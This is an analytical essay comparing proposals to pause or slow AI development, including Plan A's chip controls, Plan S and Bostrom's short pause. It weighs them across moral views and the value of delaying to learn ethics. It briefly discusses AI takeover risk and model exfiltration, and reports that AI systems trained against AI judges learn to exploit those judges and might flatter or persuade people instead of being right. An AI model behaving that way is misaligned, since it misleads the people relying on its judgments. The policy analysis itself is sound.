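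*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains how two governments that distrust each other could carry it out. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make. Most existing chips sit in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and the governments could trace the rest through customer records. The forecasters estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. All these chips would go to licensed data centres that auditors from both sides could inspect. Companies could keep training models there, up to a capability limit that the two countries would raise together.

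In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause development at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of copies of these systems would then work on alignment inside data centres with so little bandwidth that smuggling a model out over the network would take decades. The countries would build superintelligence only after solving alignment, and could extend the pause indefinitely if they failed.

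In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. He compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but thinks every alternative is worse. If the catastrophe killed everyone, Plan A would have the same delay and final risk as waiting in the ten-year example, and so about 1.77 billion expected deaths. Plan A would therefore cause fewer expected deaths than an immediate launch if that launch had more than about a 22% risk of killing everyone. In Bostrom's basic model, which assumes a higher death rate, the threshold is about 33%.

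Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, so for him Plan A easily passes both tests. The plan would look even better if medicine improved during the wait. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035 under the plan. If AI halved the number of deaths during the decade, the 22% threshold would fall to about 18%.

American nationalists would have to give up more under the plan than Chinese ones. China is behind, so Alexander expects it to welcome an enforced tie. He also worries that the race would resume through economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years. The two countries would therefore confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that both could monitor.

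Kokotajlo wants to avoid concentrating power in a few companies or governments. AI developers would have to publish how they train their systems and what values they give them, so rivals could catch up. Customers' conversations would stay private. This addresses some of the libertarian's concerns and some of the outsider's complaint about a race, but the inspections and the capability ceiling would still depend on force.

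People who care about keeping their work and customs have more to worry about. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, and the economy roughly doubles each year. A citizens' dividend makes everyone rich, but Kokotajlo expects the social change to be "bewildering and scary". Even a plan that slows AI could change society too fast for many partialists.

The forecasters say little about the far future in the main text. Alexander reports that they moved the question of who gets which galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. So longtermist concerns can shape a plan whose published case is mostly about jobs, safety and China.

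### Longer and shorter pauses

*AI 2040* sketches a halt called Plan S. In the version its forecasters like best, governments stop raising AI capabilities for at least three to five years, then proceed much more slowly than under Plan A. One of the forecasters says Plan S "might even be better than Plan A" in a discussion of the scenario and the AI Futures Project's approach.

The main reason given for preferring Plan A is that agreements deteriorate over time. One contributor estimates a 35–40% chance that the deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, split about evenly between the two outcomes. If the deal dissolved after three years, Plan A would at least have produced three years of alignment research by increasingly capable AI systems, while Plan S would have gained the same time but much less research.

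If the rate were constant, that estimate would imply about a 66% chance that a deal would avoid complete dissolution for ten years and a 29% chance that it would do so for thirty. The rate probably wouldn't be constant, because countries might get used to complying, or cheaper computing might make cheating easier. But even these rough figures make a plan that needs a deal to last thirty years look much less safe than its final risk suggests.

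Supporters of Plan S reply that it is simpler because governments only have to forbid new training until there is strong agreement that it is safe. Under Plan A, governments would have to judge whether each step is safe enough, for years and across dozens of companies. Soares also doubts that people and AI systems working together would reach the right answers about alignment. He thinks the best thing about Plan A is that it might produce enough alarming evidence to persuade leaders to switch to Plan S.

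Limits on chips might not be enough for either plan. One critic of Plan A argues that researchers could publish an algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence would run on modest hardware. He wants governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as they did with radar and nuclear weapons. A member of the Plan A team answers that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Libertarians have another reason to object, since a ban on sharing ideas would restrict people who own no special equipment.

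Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" plan requires much less, since the pause would be brief and begin only once the system existed. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were nearly tied, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. He stresses that his analysis, which considers only people now alive, doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

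In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a looser proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. That step coerces nobody, but evaluators can't slow the industry unless someone acts on their findings.

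### What each plan needs to be true

For each plan and value view, the table gives the factual premise that matters most to whether the plan would do well on that view. The partialist column covers national partiality from an American standpoint.

| Plan | Person-affecting | Longtermist | Partialist (national) | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended halt | A launch within decades would almost certainly kill everyone | The halt ends once a launch is safe | Rivals comply | Inspections never reach ordinary people |
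| Race for an American lead | The risk is already low | The winner controls its system and doesn't become a tyrant | America would probably win, and its citizens would keep control | The project puts outsiders at little risk |
| Diffusion with d/acc | AI arrives slowly, or defences keep up | Nobody gets a decisive weapon | Open technology doesn't help rivals more | No individual can do catastrophic harm |
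| Plan A | A launch now carries more than about a 22% risk | The deal lasts a decade, and expert-level AI can help solve alignment | A shared outcome is nearly as good as winning | Monitoring stays within data centres and economic zones |
| Plan S | Medicine keeps improving without stronger AI | The deal lasts for decades | No rival restarts first | The ban expires when the danger does |
| Swift to harbor, slow to berth | Research speeds up once the system exists | Developers manage to stop | The leader has a lead to spend | The pause is voluntary, and the remaining risk is small |

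Most of the cells depend mainly on facts about AI. But the premise that a shared outcome is nearly as good as winning is partly a value judgment, so two nationalists with the same forecasts could disagree about it.

### Three tests of robustness

A plan can be robust in several senses. It might not be the worst plan on any view. It might have a small worst-case loss, meaning that on every view it scores close to that view's best plan. Or it might be acceptable on most views, for example by achieving at least 80% of the best available score on each of them.

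The next calculation applies these tests to four kinds of plan, using inputs that favour caution. It treats Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" as a 50% chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, and uses his 15% for Plan A. Bostrom's illustrative rates of safety progress would cut the 50% to about 26% after a 1.3-year pause. The long halt is a hypothetical plan that lasts 30 years and has a 5% risk at the end. The years of life come from Bostrom's basic model, and the long-run chance assumes a 0.1% yearly background risk. Each percentage in brackets is a share of the best score in its column.

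| Plan | Years of life per living person | Chance of a good long-run future | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 700 (70%) | 50% (54%) | 46% |
| Swift to harbor, 1.3-year pause | 1,002 (100%) | 74% (80%) | 20% |
| Plan A, 10 years | 936 (93%) | 84% (91%) | 9% |
| Long halt, 30 years | 649 (65%) | 92% (100%) | 35% |

Going ahead without a pause is the worst plan for longtermists, and the long halt is the worst for people with a person-affecting view. Neither staged plan ranks last under either view, but avoiding last place is too easy a test, because any plan between two extremes passes it. If the planner ruled out the long halt, Plan A would be the most coercive plan left, and a libertarian who objects to enforced delay would rank it last.

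Plan A has by far the smallest worst-case loss. Plan A and Bostrom's plan both reach 80% on each view, though Bostrom's only just does. On the earlier scale, a nationalist values a national victory at 1 and a rival's victory at 0.2. With a 60% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.34, Bostrom's pause 0.50 if it doesn't shrink the lead, and Plan A 0.60 if a shared outcome is worth 0.7. The long halt is worth slightly more, at 0.67, so Plan A passes the 80% test here too. A nationalist who valued a shared outcome at only 0.4 would find Plan A no better than racing.

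Plan A is therefore acceptable on at least three of the four views, whether or not it is acceptable on the libertarian view. This fits the earlier finding that most rules for moral uncertainty favour a moderate delay, and it is the strongest evidence that staged plans do best.

Which plan does better depends heavily on the danger of launching now. If launching now carried only a 5% risk, longtermists would lose at most about 4% of their best score by doing so. Living people would lose about 17% of their expected years under Plan A, even if it removed the risk completely. Diffusion would then do better, especially since libertarians prefer it.

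The choice between the two staged plans also depends largely on whether governments are better at keeping treaties than companies are at resisting competition. Suppose Plan A had a 34% chance of collapsing halfway through, as the contributor's estimate implies over ten years, and a launch with a 50% risk followed. Its long-run score would fall from 84% to about 72%, slightly below the score of Bostrom's plan, which is also much better for living people. But the developers in Bostrom's plan have to keep a promise too. If there were more than about a 6% chance that competition would force them to launch immediately, longtermists would prefer Plan A again.

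Even the 15% risk estimate for Plan A may be too low. Alexander explains that the scenario assumes America makes only good decisions while other countries behave naturally. Comparing that scenario with an ordinary, badly run race exaggerates the advantage of slowing down. A fair comparison would use Plan A as a typical government would carry it out. If its risk then rose above about 25%, its worst-case loss would be at least as large as that of Bostrom's plan.

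### When a pause goes wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Besides covert work, military exemptions, heavy-handed enforcement and a permanent ban, he includes several that could happen without any pause. If people call for a pause in vain and no catastrophe follows, they may be ignored next time. Talk of a pause could convince governments that AI is strategically vital and speed up the race. Some campaigners might turn violent, and AI companies might unite against their critics and sideline safety researchers. Governments might also pass badly designed rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger.

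Other harms could occur during a pause. Treaty members might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. A recession could lead people to see the world as a fight over shrinking resources. The world would also remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced, including those from existing AI systems.

Defenders of a pause reply that in many of these cases the pause never properly happened, so they don't show that going faster would be safer, and that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having become totalitarian. These are good defenses of a pause that works, but a planner deciding whether to push for one also has to count the attempts that fail, which are common. Even Plan A's own forecasters give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

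Some strategists claim that a moratorium only some developers follow is the worst outcome, because the careful developers who stop lose the chance to build defences before a careless one launches a misaligned system. This claim assumes that alignment is feasible, so that a careful developer could use its lead well. If alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in the next decade, that lead would help little, and even a partial moratorium may help by slowing the work.

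Plan A has its own version of this problem, which critics call "dry tinder". Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, Kokotajlo says, a race to superintelligence could start with ten or even a hundred times as much of it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a response to the scenario, questions whether a faster race would be much more dangerous, since knowledge of how to align AI might matter more than speed. That is plausible only if the years before the breakdown produced such knowledge.

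Kokotajlo's remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the deal began, which would return everyone to roughly where they started. Buterin likes that this arrangement would let any of a few powers shut down advanced AI for everybody, including itself, but not let one disable its enemies and carry on. But the threat may not be credible. By the mid-2030s, nearly all Americans would live on a dividend tied to computing power, so a government that carried out the threat would destroy much of its own citizens' income.

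The deal could also only partly succeed because a country cheats. The forecasters put a covert project's chance of victory below 10% in their scenario and conclude that it wouldn't be worth trying. One reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China could gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. An American nationalist should take this objection seriously, but a longtermist needn't care who slows down as long as the cheaters don't reach superintelligence first.

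### Objections to Plan A

Mowshowitz sorts the other reactions to Plan A into ten main criticisms. Several come in opposite pairs. Some critics find the plan too fast and others too slow, and some think it gives the race with China too much weight and others too little. He takes this as a sign that the plan gets something right, but the evidence is weak, since a mistaken plan can also draw criticism from opposing sides.

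The loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. Mowshowitz disagrees but accepts that anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should be confident about the date. Even Kokotajlo, known for expecting advanced AI soon, gave a 10% chance that AI matching top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was more than 25 years away. Ord's own 80% range for AI that transforms the world is 3 to 100 years.

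A planner who takes this uncertainty seriously has a reason to avoid taking on the full burden of Plan A before she knows she needs it. She could build the means to inspect data centres now and start the slowdown only if AI reaches agreed levels of capability. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the plan, thinks verification and openness about research would achieve a good deal even if governments implemented the rest of the plan badly.

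Other critics say that America or China would never agree. One commentator thinks China would accept equality but never a deal that preserved an American lead. Mowshowitz replies that agreements often look impossible until a crisis, as Covid lockdowns and cash payments did. That is true, but planners can't choose when a crisis comes, so a plan that needs one may be adopted too late, or in a form so altered by panic that its designers wouldn't recognise it.

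Naam makes the strongest libertarian objection. He grants that the forecasters mean to prevent authoritarian rule, but says their controls violate the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. Mowshowitz answers that free countries restricted people much more during Covid, when an individual's risk of death was at most a few percent. This comparison shows what people will tolerate but doesn't justify either set of restrictions, and a libertarian could reasonably condemn both.

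Another reader objects that requiring companies to prove their work safe reverses the presumption of innocence and gives opponents of technology a permanent veto. The objection seems fair for a small laboratory, but requiring proof before a launch that might kill everyone resembles stopping a man who wants to play Russian roulette on his neighbours, and Nozick would allow us to stop him.

### Whether anyone can compare the plans

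All these comparisons assume that a planner can at least roughly estimate a plan's overall effects. According to the argument from unawareness, planners can't do this, because people can't even conceive of many of the futures that a halt or a race might lead to. The futures they do think of, such as "misaligned AI takes over", are vague and cover thousands of possible worlds, some much worse than others.

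On this argument, an honest planner should have a set of combinations of probabilities and values that fit her evidence equally well, rather than a single probability for each outcome. She can call one plan better than another only if it ranks higher on every combination in the set. If the ranking changes between combinations, the plans are incomparable, and she has no reason based on overall consequences to choose either.

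Suppose a halt lowers the chance of an AI takeover by five percentage points, raises the chance of a free human future by four and raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one. If those futures are worth 0, 1 and −1, the halt adds 0.03 to the expected value of the future. But if a future under AI successors is worth 0.7 and a free human future only 0.6, with dictatorship still at −1, the halt subtracts 0.021. Nobody has strong evidence for either set of values, so on this argument a longtermist can't say whether the halt helps.

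The argument's defenders object to averaging the two results because any weights would be arbitrary and because people find considerations in a biased way. People notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, and can't tell how the ones they miss would change the result. The planner can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, because she has no evidence that they do.

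This is a serious problem for precise claims about the far future, including the long-run column in the table above. But requiring a plan to do best on every admissible combination seems too strict. A planner who followed that rule could never prefer avoiding a nuclear war on longtermist grounds, since she can always imagine a world in which the war prevents something worse. Most people would take that as a reason to doubt the rule. The objection also doesn't support racing or doing nothing, since their effects are just as hard to foresee.

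The argument is much weaker against the other three views. A person-affecting planner mostly needs to know how many people will die over the next few decades and whether superintelligence would save or kill them. Those forecasts are poor, but they cover a shorter period and fewer kinds of outcome. A nationalist is concerned with the fate of one country. A libertarian who treats rights as strict limits can reject a search of someone's home without estimating its effect on the distant future.

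A planner with credence in all four views could therefore accept the argument and still choose a plan. Longtermism would not rank the plans, so her choice would depend on the other three views. If launching now carries a 50% risk, she would have good reason to slow down, because living people would gain hundreds of years of expected life from either staged plan. She would have much less reason to support a thirty-year halt, which is worse for living people than not pausing at all.

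## Delay as a way to learn which values are right

The comparisons so far hold the planner's credence in each moral view fixed. But during a decade of delay, people could think more about ethics, and the planner might become much surer which view is right. Delay would then have a benefit that the timing models leave out, because each model assumes a single moral view.

### What an answer would be worth

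The value of moral information is the expected gain from choosing after learning it instead of before. MacAskill and colleagues define moral information as anything that should change someone's credence in a fundamental moral claim, including arguments, intuitions and experiences.

Suppose a planner has equal credence in the longtermist and person-affecting views and can launch superintelligence now or in 5, 10 or 29 years. On the earlier figures, if she has to commit today, her best choice is five years, which averages 94.45% of each view's best score. Suppose instead that after five years she will learn for certain which view is right. If it is the person-affecting view, she launches at once and gets 97.7%. If it is longtermism, she waits until year 29 and gets 100%. The average is 98.85%, so the information is worth 4.4 points to her, though it would be worth nothing to someone already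 certain of either view.

Slow answers are worth less. If the answer took ten years, the gain would fall to about 1.3 points, and if it took more than about eleven, she would do better to commit today. In these new calculations, unreliable answers are also worth less.

| How often the inquiry gives the right answer | Gain from a five-year inquiry |
|---|---|
| Always | 4.4 points |
| 90% of the time | 2.2 points |
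| 75% of the time | 0.9 points |
| 58% of the time or less | None |

In the last row, she would launch after five years whatever the inquiry concluded. MacAskill and colleagues get a similar result for a foundation with $10 million, which can either prevent malaria or pay for campaigns to free hens from cages. Its leader is 99% sure that the hens' conditions don't matter morally, so she should fund malaria prevention. Yet she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to know for certain whether they do. If philosophical argument were right 75% of the time, its conclusion would be worth only about $300,000 to her. At 70% it would be worth nothing, because she would fund malaria prevention whatever it concluded.

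These calculations count, for each view, only what happens if that view is correct. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, shows that the usual way of calculating expected choiceworthiness can give the opposite result. In his example, a woman can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or bet it on a fair coin toss for a mug worth 96. She doesn't know whether it is rational to avoid risk, and an oracle offers to tell her for free. The bet scores 36, keeping the sticker scores 32 and asking the oracle scores 31, so by this method she should decline the oracle's offer.

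The AI planner faces the same problem. On the person-affecting view, the five-year inquiry has a 50% chance of converting her to longtermism, after which she would wait until year 29. If each view's evaluation of the inquiry includes the case where she ends up rejecting that view, the inquiry scores about 88%, and she should refuse it. Russell's remedy is to use each theory's evaluations only on the assumption that the theory is true. But anyone who uses this remedy and thinks that avoiding risk might be rational will sometimes have to turn down free factual information.

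Russell's remedy seems right for a planner who is unsure, but it won't persuade people who have made up their minds. For example, a patients' group that is sure of the person-affecting view would see a national ethics commission mainly as a risk that someone will talk the government into a thirty-year delay.

### How far a future can fall short

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that it matters enormously which moral view is right, even once humanity has survived, because a peaceful and prosperous future could still fall far short of the best possible. As an illustration, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then reach a future worth 10% of the best one it could achieve. Removing the risk of catastrophe would add two percentage points of the best future's value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72. He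 concedes that the second task is probably harder to make progress on.

A single moral mistake could account for much of the shortfall. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger who was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, gives an example from population ethics in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). On the total view, a future designed for a critical-level view might achieve about 1% of the possible value. On the critical-level view, the best future on the total view might be worse than nothing, because it could contain vast numbers of people whose lives are below the critical level.

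Planners can't avoid the problem by averaging the views, because the answer also depends on how the views are compared. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse consider three utilitarian views. The first sets no limit on how good or bad the world can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be. A "common-sense utopia", roughly today's society without its worst problems, is worth one ten-thousandth as much as the best future on the first view but 80% as much on the other two.

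A planner with equal credence in all three must choose between a cautious option and an ambitious one. The cautious option offers a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option offers a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future.

| How the planner puts the three views on one scale | Result |
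|---|---|
| All agree on the gap between extinction and the best future | Cautious option, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction |
| Variance normalisation | Nearly a tie, slightly favouring the cautious option |
| Matching the views in pairs where they share content | Ambitious option, by a wide margin |

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the first scale partly because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. On that scale, the discovery would have cut the unlimited view's influence to less than a billionth of its previous level. On the methods MacAskill and Moorhouse find most plausible, the unlimited view has more influence than the others, so a planner who is unsure among the three should also be hard to satisfy. They don't draw a stronger conclusion, and the table is a good reason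 not to.

This makes moral learning more valuable, since more depends on the answer, but also harder, because an inquiry would have to settle how to compare views as well as which to believe. According to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, there is little reason to expect that a lot more reflection would make people less demanding.

Delaying to learn which values are right matters most to planners with some credence in longtermism. If only people alive today count, a common-sense utopia in which they stay healthy for centuries gives them most of what they could want.

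### Pausing to do philosophy

The "long reflection" is a proposed period in which humanity, having made itself reasonably safe, would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Some advocates of a halt want it to begin now with a global ban on powerful AI, with governments deciding whether and how to build such AI only after great progress in moral philosophy. They argue that alignment isn't enough, because an operator's intentions may be bad. Courts, elections and bargaining currently limit the damage from people's conflicting goals, but these advocates say an obedient superintelligence could let one operator override all three.

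The danger is real, but a ban that lasted until philosophers agreed on which values are right would probably be permanent, since they have argued about this for more than two thousand years. A more modest aim would be to wait only until people agreed on how to live with their disagreements, for example by dividing power so that nobody could impose one view on everyone.

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI and philosophy, made a more specific case in an online exchange with MacAskill. He thinks society probably can't reduce some of the dangers of AI to an acceptable level without pausing for several decades. How to treat AI systems may depend on understanding consciousness, and protecting people from AI manipulation may require an account of what makes philosophical reasoning good, which he calls metaphilosophy. He also worries that if people try to solve these problems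 without admitting how long that might take, their careers and reputations will come to depend on having solutions, making them harder to persuade that a pause is necessary.

MacAskill favours a slower transition too, including a pause when AI reaches roughly human level. But he expects most of the benefit to come early. He thinks stretching a burst of rapid AI self-improvement from six months to a year would be at least as valuable as stretching it from one decade to two, and far easier.

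Dai disagrees partly because several problems might all need solving. As an illustration, Dai assumes there are four, each with a 50% chance of being solved without a pause, and that each decade of pause halves the remaining chance of failure. The table shows what these assumptions imply.

| Length of pause | Chance that all four problems are solved |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 10 years | 32% |
| 20 years | 59% |
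| 30 years | 77% |

The second decade adds slightly more than the first, and going from six months to a year adds only about one percentage point. Dai gives two more reasons why long pauses might be worthwhile. New technology might make humans more intelligent, and humanity might eventually understand enough to make a nearly optimal decision about AI, which would make the last bit of progress very valuable.

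MacAskill's estimate is about months in which advanced AI systems do much of the research, while Dai's formula is mostly about years of human thought. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI can do philosophy.

The aim of learning which values are right also affects when to pause. Dai's opponent in a related discussion thinks a pause might be ten times more useful once AI can help substantially, and that a pause just after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing. Dai replies that there could be two pauses. Developers could use the first to make AI systems better at philosophy, and the experience would make the second easier to arrange. The opponent answers that a first pause without results could make people unwilling to try again.

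### Letting AI settle the question

Bentham's Bulldog thinks humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. He expects such systems to be wiser than people, and more virtuous because developers can train them for it. They could also think fast enough to keep up when important decisions come quickly. He thinks they should follow the moral truths if there are any, and otherwise act as a moral parliament would, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection.

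He sets demanding conditions for handing over control. People would need strong evidence that the systems are aligned, skilled at philosophy, stable in their preferences except when they have reason to change, and unwilling to lock in their present values. The systems should also have made good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company, and people should consult them on major decisions first. Ideally, some legal process would let people take the power back. He says his argument is mainly about whether to hand over decisions, not when, so it isn't a case for launching early. But if he is right, decades of human reflection beforehand would be a poor use of time.

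His best argument against human reflection is that people wouldn't act on what they learned. Most people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. He expects voters would ignore a superintelligence that told them the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously. This is also a reason not to expect much from a long reflection run by ordinary governments.

Dai worries mainly that nobody knows how to judge progress in philosophy except by asking people, and that it might be easier for AI systems to persuade people than to be right. Developers already use AI systems as judges when training some other AI systems, and Dai says the systems being trained often learn to exploit the judges' weaknesses. Well-meaning AI could corrupt human values in the same way, by producing bad arguments that sound good or by flattering people's bad ideas. It might also give different people different answers,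 and Dai wonders what Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, will tell Musk about philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes testing AI systems on philosophical benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better than the best humans. This would expose poor reasoning, but it doesn't answer Dai's objection, because a persuasive system might fool the philosophers too. He also suggests that governments require AI systems from several companies to agree before acting on their plans. That would help if a company had built its own interests into its system, but it would help less if the systems shared errors from training on much the same human writing.

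Another participant in the exchange objected that Dai's standard is too high, because the alternative to AI advice is the judgment of current political leaders, not of a careful assembly of philosophers, and AI may already reason about ethics better than those leaders do. This seems a good reason for leaders to consult AI. It is a weaker reason to give AI control, since leaders can reject bad advice but might not be able to take power back.

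### What the argument assumes

The case for pausing to learn assumes that moral inquiry makes progress. MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating this from how often past study changed people's minds and how much the changes mattered. They acknowledge that frequent changes might instead show overconfidence, but they think people more often resist changing their moral beliefs when they should. In the worked example, the inquiry had to be right more than 58% of the time. On a question that has divided philosophers for generations, a narrow majority after five more years might not meet that standard. The case doesn't require moral realism, since an anti-realist can still want to know what she would value after careful thought.

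Institutions also have to act on what they learn. If there is only a 50% chance that a government would change its launch date in response to the inquiry, the information is worth half as much.

The halt must be reversible. If the five-year inquiry had more than about a 4.5% chance of turning into a permanent ban, the planner would do better with a five-year delay that was certain to end. An inquiry with no deadline is especially prone to this, since someone can always ask for more time.

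Finally, the argument assumes that an early launch would lock values in. If it didn't, people could do most of their moral thinking afterwards, with more help and less hurry. *Better Futures* includes an essay arguing that lasting lock-in is likely soon, partly because advanced technology would give whoever is in charge much greater control over the future. Bentham's Bulldog thinks developers can avoid this by training AI to take the risk seriously. Even if he is right, and moral learning about what to do with the future can wait until after a safe transition, learning how much extinction risk to accept is useful only before the launch.

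### The price in lives

For a planner with a person-affecting view, delaying launch for moral learning means losing lives that an earlier launch could save. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day from all causes, so if a successful launch would end almost all death at once, an extra month of reflection would mean about five million more deaths. The planner should count only the deaths during the time that reflection adds beyond what safety research needs anyway.

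Waiting to learn which values are right is hardest to justify for a planner who is already fairly confident. With 90% credence in the person-affecting view, the planner in the worked example should wait for a certain answer only if it would arrive within about four years. Waiting would lose lives that matter on the view she mostly believes, and the answer would probably confirm that view.

Much of the learning doesn't require a pause, however. MacAskill and colleagues observe that foundations and governments almost never spend money on finding out which moral views are right. Saving 170,000 lives through charity, at the earlier figure of $3,200 each, would cost $544 million, enough to pay more than 5,000 philosophers $100,000 each for a year. A government could hire them while development continued, and ask for a longer delay only if their work began to change its views.
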